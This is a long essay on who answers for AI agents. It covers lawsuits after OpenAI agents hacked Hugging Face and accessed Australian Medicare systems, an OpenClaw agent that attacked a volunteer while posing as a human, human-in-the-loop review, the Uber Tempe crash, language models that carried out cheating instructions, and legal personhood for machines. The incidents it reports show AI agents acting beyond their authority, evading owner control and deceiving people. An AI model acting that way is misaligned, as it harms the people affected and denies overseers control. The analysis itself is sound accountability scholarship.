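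Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff for the hack it suffered, but it indicated that it would not take legal action. Nvidia then agreed to buy it. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), decided that somebody had to sue. LASST sued in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

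LASST relies on section 1714.46 to block the reply that the agents acted by themselves, but it faces at least three difficulties:

- California's computer crime law covers people who access a system "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI can say that it did not know, which is different from saying that the AI acted autonomously.
- Section 1714.46 speaks of harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it.
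- LASST is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which generally requires private claimants to have lost money or property.

A court could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI should answer for its agents.

Public officials are better placed to sue, because they normally don't need to have suffered a loss themselves. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the incident on a lack of safeguards. Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General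 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The lawsuits are at an early stage.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September by Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models. Painter said that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, and he asked for more public reporting of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The day before, Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. It was still voluntary in December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

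The Australian case came closer to what Bovens means by accountability, because someone from OpenAI had to explain the company's conduct and take questions in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to come. Kwon apologised, called the company's response "not good enough", and said it would now notify affected parties immediately. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The government set up a task force to investigate and is considering new regulation.

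Much of the questioning concerned the delay. The access happened on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access, by emailing a publicly available address. Officials may not have handled the news well either, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

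A forum cannot demand an account of an incident it does not know about. Australia learned of the access because OpenAI reviewed its own records and chose to report what it found. A liability rule does not help in such a case unless another rule requires the operator to look for incidents and disclose them by a deadline.

OpenAI has faced some consequences. It paused training of its latest models, held one model back, and received a good deal of bad publicity. But the pause was its own decision, and as of early December no court or regulator was known to have imposed a penalty. These cases give little support to the idea that autonomous machines leave nobody to answer for them, because everyone knew whom to ask. The harder problem was finding a forum with both the information and the power to act on the answers.

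### When nobody knows who runs the agent

Even identifying the company can be difficult. The software registry RubyGems had trouble with hundreds of suspicious packages in May 2026. Independent researchers later connected them to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating. If the agents had belonged to a private individual who left no such clue, it might have been impossible to find anyone to ask about them.

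An OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nguyen and colleagues report that nobody could identify the agent's operator for more than a week. Observers saw only the agent's invented human identity, so they had nobody else to blame. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

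Nguyen and colleagues use this case to illustrate their claim that some combinations of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

They drew their list of conditions from published research and interviews. They first narrowed down 472 database search results and added works found through citations, ending with 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven who study technology in its social setting) that they had conducted for a broader project. This produced 20 conditions in nine categories, each with a diagnostic question, such as whether it is clear which organisation is accountable when several are involved. Finally, they applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, the volunteer's account and a security analysis, and detected 17 of the 20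 conditions.

It is worrying that OpenClaw's software licence disclaims liability for everyone in a five-layer supply chain, that the agent can edit the file that describes its own character, and that no central switch can turn off all copies. The interviews also showed that many people who build AI systems have never come across the accountability standards that apply to them, a problem the 15 papers had missed. If builders don't know about the existing standards, a new one will not help much.

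However, the figure of 17 out of 20 is less informative than it sounds, and the questions work better as a checklist than as a score. Some would get the same answer for any current AI system, however well its owner behaved. They ask whether the system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or experience consequences. A hospital's scheduling agent would fail all three, even with a named director, full insurance and complete logs. Other conditions overlap, and the method has no rule for how much each should count. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single case and chose an unusually autonomous system. Until somebody applies the questions to a well-run system, we do not know how well they separate good arrangements from bad ones.

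Nguyen and colleagues say that accountability is impossible *within a persisting configuration*, whatever effort is made. This is true almost by definition, since if an arrangement includes no identifiable operator, nobody can call the operator to account until the arrangement changes. They accept that such arrangements can often be changed. Allocating duties clearly would fix some conditions, and new liability rules could fix most of the others, although those who benefit from the present rules will resist.

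They think the machine itself still cannot be held accountable. Where that is the only option left, they recommend making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting where people may use the machine. So the paper gives a good reason to refuse a machine when nobody will agree to answer for it, but it does not show that machines must stay out of every role.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A proposal from Harvard starts from the same distinction between machines with and without an owner. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain model it on medieval English law, which, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains, treated animals differently according to how dangerous they were and whether anyone controlled them. They sort AI systems in the same way:

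| | Somebody is accountable for it | Nobody is accountable for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects its mistakes and compensates people | Fox, such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified: people mostly tolerate it |
| **High risk** | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation, and the owner is liable | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents: regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

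A computer science professor interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues made the same comparison, saying that someone bitten by a dog sues its owner. The comparison is a good answer to Matthias because owners are liable even though nobody can fully predict a dog, and people still keep dogs despite that liability.

At common law, a dog's owner was traditionally liable without fault only if they knew the dog was dangerous, so they were sometimes not liable for the first bite. The Hawley–Murphy bill would put developers in a similar position, except that its "had reason to know" standard is stricter. A dog owner may have no way to discover that a dog is dangerous before it first bites someone, but a developer can test what an agent can do before releasing it.

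Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face incident as one version of the wolf scenario, which seems wrong on the proposal's own terms. The agents escaped their owner's control, but everybody soon knew who the owner was, and several people have sued it. A pit bull that jumps the fence still has an owner. If escaping turned it into a wolf, a company could avoid liability by losing control of its agents, and the law would reward carelessness that it ought to discourage.

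To make untraceable agents rare, Weinstock suggests that agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify the agent and its owner and list the agent's permissions. For agents that nobody can trace, he suggests industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds, or making the agents themselves liable, much as corporations are. A compensation fund would pay victims, but it would not deter an operator whom nobody can find.

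According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, a bill drafted by Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a register of companies that sell agent software, and people could use the register to find out who owns an agent.

Tags and registers have a weakness: the operators who most need to be identified have the most reason not to register. The OpenClaw agent posed as a human, who wouldn't need a tag. The scheme therefore depends on whoever controls access to check identities. A bank can refuse instructions from an unidentified agent, since it already checks who its customers are. An open-source project that accepts contributions from strangers would have to start checking everybody, and might lose many of its volunteers.

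Before an institution gives an agent a role, it can insist on a named operator who has enough money or insurance to cover the harm the agent might do. It can also require the operator, by contract, to report incidents within a fixed number of days. If no operator will accept those terms, the people who know the agent best may not trust it enough to answer for it.

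## Checking that the named human can really answer

A hospital can easily name someone to answer for its scheduling agent, such as a theatre manager who approves every booking. But if the agent makes 100 bookings a day and she has an hour to check them, she gets 36 seconds for each. That's long enough to see that a booking has a patient, a date and a surgeon, but not to notice that half the file belongs to another patient with the same surname. If the agent then cancels an urgent operation, her name will be on the cancellation even though she had almost no chance of preventing it.

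Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what a machine produces, is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin objects that rules requiring this safeguard make somebody be present without ensuring that they can oversee anything.

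### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to make someone answer for a machine's decision only if they could have recognised a bad one and stopped it. They need four things to do that:

- **Information.** The reviewer must see the facts behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what happened without them at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that the reactor needed.
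- **Time.** The University of Michigan's Ford School (2025) quotes Ben Green, who teaches there, as saying that overseers often fail because they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases.
- **Competence.** Skills fade when a machine does most of the work. Two of the three pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, had flown mainly highly automated Airbuses, and they did not carry out the standard response to a stall. Sometimes no amount of skill is enough. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor cannot check it by looking at the same scan.
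- **Power to refuse.** The reviewer must be able to say no without suffering for it. Htin describes social workers who use prediction software in child welfare cases. If they override it and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too.

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no minimum review time, so an organisation could appoint a well-qualified reviewer and still give her 36 seconds per case.

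### Signs that a review is empty

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors' signatures gave patients little protection.

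An approval rate close to 100% is another warning sign, but a less reliable one, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If an agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the reviewer rejects only five, she has approved at least 45 errors. But if the agent makes only one error in 10,000 decisions, even a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything.

Britain's data protection regulator warns that if human reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the law may treat the decisions as fully automated.

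An organisation can also plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test security staff this way by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The theatre manager's hospital could slip 20 faulty bookings a month into her queue and remove any she approves before they reach a patient. If she catches only four, the hospital learns before anyone is hurt that her approval offers little protection.

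### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the algorithm, understands it and doesn't rely on it too heavily. Green found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, which lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

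Later experiments support his doubts about reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced also fell, from 82% to 46%.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an experiment by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Half of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and this group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

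Htin cites a more dramatic 2016 study in which participants in a simulated fire followed a robot that had malfunctioned earlier instead of taking a clearly marked exit. But people in a smoky building have little time to think, so the radiologists are a better guide to office work.

Defenders of human review could reply that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. If the theatre manager catches a third of the agent's dangerous errors, she spares the patients those errors would have harmed. That is a good reason to keep her as a safety measure, provided she doesn't also overrule the agent when it is right. But it doesn't follow that she should answer for the two-thirds she misses, if the hospital knew that anyone in her job would miss them. The person who decided that this much checking was enough is better placed to defend that decision.

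Green proposes something similar for governments. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This process would be slow for a hospital buying scheduling software, but the hospital's board could still ask for the same evidence.

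### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Elish uses the crash to illustrate what she calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators reported the software failures two months later.

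According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), Uber's self-driving Volvo detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking might have stopped the car, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had failed too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. She had been streaming the TV show *The Voice*. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture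 Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the mistakes of both the driver and the car "symptoms of a deeper problem".

The legal consequences fell mostly on Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Uber suspended its tests for months and sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

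Vasquez was partly to blame for the crash. She could see the road, she had a brake pedal, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. Htin attributes her distraction to *vigilance decrement*, the tendency of people to get worse at spotting problems the longer they passively watch for them. This can't be the whole explanation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, and her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Complacency that built up over many uneventful trips seems more likely.

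Even so, Uber could have expected this. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a reliable machine and then taking over in seconds, and Google had given up on cars that needed a person to do that. Uber gave one person that job and did not do enough to check whether she was doing it. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but a forum that held only her to account would have left the company free to put the next driver in the same position.

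Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents after technicians typed commands quickly, and the public mostly blamed the machine. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones tend to form straight after a widely reported accident, so an organisation would do well not to name a culprit in its first press release.

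### When nobody present can change the decision

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for an arrangement that keeps complaints from reaching anyone who could be blamed. One of his examples comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where the airline KLM shredded 440 squirrels in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and whoever wrote those instructions had presumably not anticipated a shipment of live squirrels.

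Air passengers meet a milder version when an airline cancels their flight. The employee at the desk didn't make the decision and can't reverse it. Passengers realise that shouting at her is unfair, and the managers who could change the policy never hear them. For Davies, people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, and a sink cuts the link between them and the people who suffer from it. Sinks aren't always sinister, because a large organisation has to decide many things by rule when its managers can't deal with every case themselves.

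An AI agent makes it easy to build a sink by accident. The patient's family complains to the theatre manager, who says the system cancelled the operation. The vendor says the hospital chose the settings. The hospital's board says the manager approves every booking. Liability rules may still make the hospital pay, but payment alone doesn't get the complaint to anyone who can change how the agent works.

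A simple way to look for a sink is to make a complaint and follow it. If a tester reports a wrong cancellation to the front desk, somebody with the power to change the agent's instructions should read it within a few days. If the report leads only to a standard apology, the hospital has a sink, whatever its organisation chart shows.

### Cheating through a machine

So far the people in charge have meant well, but someone may also hand a task to a machine to avoid doing the dishonest part themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

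They began with a game in which participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported the results. Each report earned one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, so anybody could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The machines differed in how participants gave them instructions:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
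|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 6" | about 75% |
| Chose example data from which the machine would learn | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The pattern was much the same in a repeat where participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Somebody who writes "if 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that it is a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit never requires them to spell out what the machine will do.

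They then compared machines with human helpers, using written instructions for both. In the die game, participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. But the human helpers often refused, even though refusing cost them money. Across this game and a second one about declaring income for tax, they carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating. The four language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

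Warnings in the prompt helped, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. It worked best when the researchers added it to the user's own instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped less. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The stakes were also tiny, and people might behave differently when a job or a licence is at risk.

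The findings about the dial depend on people rather than models, so they should go out of date more slowly. They matter to anyone who has to answer for an agent. A sales director who tells an agent to "maximise renewals" can later say, perhaps sincerely, that she never asked it to mislead customers. An organisation can make this excuse harder to use by requiring her to list the methods the agent may not use and sign the list. This also makes it clear that a human safeguard is missing, since a junior salesperson might have refused to mislead a customer and the director can't count on the agent to refuse.

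### Whom people blame

After a machine causes harm, people may blame the wrong party or want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) sets out John Danaher's argument for a *retribution gap*. The argument starts from the responsibility gap and adds that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If nobody is to blame for what a machine did, that desire has no just target.

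Danaher worries that people will pick scapegoats, or lose trust in the law when it refuses to punish anyone. Manufacturers could also encourage the public to blame the robot. Even those who deny that responsibility gaps exist should care about the desire to punish, because people may not direct their anger at the human who deserves it.

Kneer and Christen tested how 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany assign responsibility. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, and a pilot who instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Half read that the pilot was an experienced human, and half that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on a scale from one to seven.

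Participants held the robot pilot less responsible than the human one, but their average rating for the robot was above the midpoint of the scale. In Japan alone, the robot's score did not differ significantly from the midpoint. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot, although he had given the same order in both versions. The average rating for the general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the two versions. It looks as though people had a certain amount of blame to assign and moved some of it from the pilot to the general.

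This only partly supports Danaher. The participants rated responsibility but weren't asked whether they wanted to punish anyone. A difference that wasn't significant may also be real but too small to detect with 307 people. And a war crime is an extreme case, so reactions to a cancelled operation may be weaker.

If the pattern does carry over, the family would probably hold the theatre manager more responsible for the agent's mistake than for the same mistake by a human scheduler on her staff, whether or not she had a better chance of catching it. They might still blame her less than if she had cancelled the operation herself. The general who sent the robot got less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bomb, and Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. A manager who delegates to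 a machine can therefore get more or less blame than she deserves.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have had less trouble deciding who is responsible when a language model invents legal precedents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He saw nothing wrong with using AI for help, but federal rules treat a lawyer's signature as a promise that somebody has made reasonable inquiries.

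Fining LoDuca was fairer than fining the theatre manager would be. He could have looked up each case in a legal database within minutes, he had the training to understand what he found, and he could have refused to sign. A court can also confirm the mistake easily, since a decision either exists or doesn't, and the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check.

Fines for filing invented material are fair, but they haven't stopped the filings. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving such material, which held about 500 cases by late October 2025. He said that year that new cases had gone from about two a week to two or three a day, more than two years after the first well-known fine. The increase doesn't show that lawyers became more careless, because many of the cases involve people who represent themselves and the use of AI grew quickly over the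 same period.

Some judges have concluded that fines are too weak. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer fake citations. The size of the fines may not be the main problem, though. If checking the citations takes an hour worth $400, a $5,000 fine already makes checking worthwhile for anyone who sees at least an 8% chance of getting caught with a fake. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. A larger fine won't deter a lawyer who doesn't suspect that any citations are fake, so courts may do better by making lawyers attach a copy of every decision they cite.

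The hospital could put its theatre manager in a position more like LoDuca's by giving her less to approve. If she reviewed only the cancellations of urgent operations, perhaps three a day, she would have 20 minutes for each, enough to open the file, ring the surgeon and refuse if necessary. The hospital's board would then have to answer for letting the other 97 bookings through unchecked.

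## Making the machine itself liable

If no person can fairly answer for a machine, a legislature could let victims sue the machine itself, much as people already sue companies. A company can be sued because it has *legal personhood*, the legal status of being able to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Nothing has to be conscious to have this status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. A legislature could also make a machine a legal person, but whether anyone would be better off depends partly on how closely the machine resembles a company.

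### Why it makes sense to sue a company

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and nearly 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List uses the case to argue that the law should not look only at individuals. When many people each contributed a little, the company itself should answer, and a court or regulator can take its money or its permission to operate. (Britain has since made organisations criminally liable for deaths caused by gross failures of management.)

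He thinks AI systems could leave similar responsibility gaps, but he considers a machine responsible only if it meets his three conditions of moral judgment, knowledge and control, however convenient it would be to have something to blame. The hospital's scheduling agent would have to recognise that cancelling an urgent operation is worse than cancelling a routine one, have access to the surgeon's letter, and have instructions that let it do something other than cancel.

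List argues that well-organised companies already meet all three conditions, and many have a compliance department or an ethics committee to help them judge what is right. A regulator can ask a company why it did something, dispute the answer and persuade it to change its policy. He sees no reason in principle why a computer could not take part in the same kind of exchange, though he does not claim that any existing system can. Engineers might write moral rules into a system, or train it on thousands of examples of good decisions. Training may capture more of human moral judgment, since nobody can write enough rules to cover every situation, but rules are easier to check in advance.

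List proposes that regulators permit an autonomous system in high-stakes uses, such as medicine, finance and war, only if it is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance may also be needed to pay fines and compensation. Where making the system responsible is unrealistic, he suggests making its owner or operator pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault.

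For now, only the part of List's rule about representatives has much practical effect, and it requires a person or company to answer for the machine. A vendor would find it hard to prove that its agent has moral agency, and the models that bought uncertified toner to save money give little reason to expect otherwise. The person or company can agree to pay the machine's debts, but a contract cannot make them deserve blame for something they could not have prevented.

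If machines become legal persons, List thinks the people involved should remain responsible for their own part, including those who knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. Directors are treated the same way when a company breaks the law. He also separates legal personhood from moral importance. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it to educate people, and nobody has to believe that the university matters for its own sake. He would give machines legal rights only if doing so served humans and perhaps other living creatures. This is a sensible test for a legislator because it replaces a question about the nature of machines with one about the effects of a law.

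### Where the comparison breaks down

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that we can learn almost nothing about the moral responsibility of machines from companies. A company consists of people and can act only through them, whereas an AI agent is not made up of people and can act without them once it is running.

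One of the main reasons for punishing a company is the effect on the people in it. A fine usually hurts the shareholders, which gives them a reason to watch the board more closely and warns the shareholders of other companies. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that an AI agent has no members to respond in this way. They compare punishing a driverless car by giving it a computer virus to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

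They also imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages. The system goes on discriminating even after he gives up his racist beliefs. But if every member of a racist organisation gave up those beliefs, the organisation would change, because its members would stop applying its racist policies.

Punishing a machine is sometimes easier to justify than punishing a company. Fining a company can hurt cleaners and customers who did nothing wrong, which some philosophers regard as unjust collective punishment. Bhargava and Velasquez think that punishing an AI agent avoids this objection because the agent is not made up of people who could be hurt. They also argue that a company nearly always has the excuse that it could only do what its members made it do, and that an autonomous machine would not have this excuse.

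Their argument is persuasive about a machine that owns nothing and belongs to nobody, but weaker when somebody else has provided money for the machine. If a court takes £50,000 from a fund that the hospital set aside for its scheduling agent, the hospital loses £50,000 and has a reason to supervise the agent better. Its patients may also wait longer for treatment, so innocent people can suffer after all. A penalty on a machine can therefore work by affecting people, much as a fine on a company does, provided those people stand to lose enough.

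Bhargava and Velasquez accept that corporate personhood may be enough legal precedent for making machines legal persons. But they think we can learn little about moral responsibility from such precedents, since the law can treat anything as responsible and has treated pigs, rats and grasshoppers that way.

### Companies staffed by machines

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote in 2019 that both sides of the debate agreed that a company acts through human beings. Companies now increasingly also act through AI agents, which buy supplies, set prices and answer customers.

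Suppose a regulator fines a mortgage lender £1 million for discrimination. If people make the lending decisions, shareholders lose money, directors may worry about their jobs, and managers may rewrite the rules. Loan officers may feel ashamed, refuse to apply a rule they think is illegal, or report it. If agents make the decisions, shareholders still lose money and directors still have a reason to act. But the company no longer has the junior employees who might have noticed the problem or refused to take part, and even if the directors want to stop the discrimination, it continues until somebody changes the agents.

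At the extreme, a company could have one passive owner and no employees. A fine can still take the money he invested, but there is no manager for a court to disqualify and no employee whose career is at risk. If he invested very little, hardly anything discourages misconduct. A regulator could require such companies to hold more capital, or to name a director with the time and knowledge to supervise the agents.

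In criminal cases, courts usually attribute knowledge or intention to a company only if somebody who works there had it. If two pricing agents collude and no employee knows, prosecutors may be unable to show a guilty mind. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has argued that courts should sometimes treat a company's algorithms as part of the company's own mind, so that it cannot escape conviction by automating the offence.

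Automation could also undermine List's reason for thinking companies are responsible. A referee of his paper suggested that a company may be able to discuss reasons only because its members can. List replies that it matters only whether the company as a whole can discuss them, not how it does so. But a company that replaces its compliance department with AI agents that cannot really discuss reasons may lose this ability and keep its legal personhood, since the law doesn't test companies for moral agency. It can still be sued, but a regulator who asks it for reasons may get fluent text rather than a real discussion of them.

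### From artificial trustees to electronic persons

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined a system that begins by advising a human trustee and gradually takes over until the human has nothing left to do. One objection was that a system that mismanaged the trust could not pay compensation or be punished. Solum answered that insurance could cover the compensation, and that the difficulty of punishing something that isn't human already arises with companies.

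In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The most controversial proposal was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament had no power to create this status itself.

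More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected each legal model for giving robots this status. They argued that a robot could not have the status of a human being, because it would then have human rights such as dignity and citizenship. Nor could it have the status of a company, because people represent and direct a company. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, said that manufacturers were trying to avoid responsibility for their machines.

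The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a more careful case against it in 2017. They accepted that the law could make a machine a legal person, but asked whether this would serve the human beings the law exists to protect. They thought it would probably do more harm than good, because people could use machines to shield themselves from liability, and a machine that violated somebody's rights might have nothing to pay with. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that ran out of money in 1985 while trying to keep up the price of tin. Its creditors sued the member states, which were wealthy and easy to find, but the British courts held that the debts belonged to the council alone because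 it was a separate legal person.

These objections are strongest when a machine takes the place of a defendant who could have paid. A victim who can already sue a solvent hospital gains nothing if the law requires her to sue its software instead. The more recent proposals therefore focus on machines with no obvious owner, or are designed to let victims still recover money from the owner.

### Registration and a separate fund

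The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh proposed in 2025 that AI agents might have to register before they take part in the economy. The registration could link an agent to a human or company that accepts liability for it. Alternatively, the agent could become a legal person with its own assets, which a court could use to compensate anyone the agent harmed.

Leibo and colleagues think a rule requiring a human owner will not be enough. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. Other owners may hide behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to one in maritime law, where a ship can cause great damage while its owner is in another country. A court can arrest the ship itself, and if the owner doesn't turn up to defend the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay the victim.

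The comparison with ships shows that a court can have a useful defendant without deciding whether the defendant has a mind. But a ship is valuable, and its owner can't replace it by copying a file. Seizing one copy of a program achieves little if an identical copy can start up elsewhere. A court can more usefully take an agent's money and its registration, which Leibo and colleagues suggest treating as its right to do business. An agent that lost its registration would become something like a medieval outlaw, since banks, customers and other agents would refuse to deal with it.

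An agent might get around this by copying itself and registering under a new name, as the owners of a failed company might start another. Leibo and colleagues want to make new identities harder to obtain. A registrar could verify a human operator, require a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, and check for banned agents using new names. The few companies that run large models could also refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. In another version, an agent could register only if another party agreed to monitor it. If the agent caused harm, its supervisors and the other agents in its organisation could also face milder sanctions. This might encourage them to watch each other, though agents that share a model may miss the same problems.

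Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, assume that the companies that provide the underlying models are already accountable. This is a large assumption because a fault in the model can affect every agent built on it.

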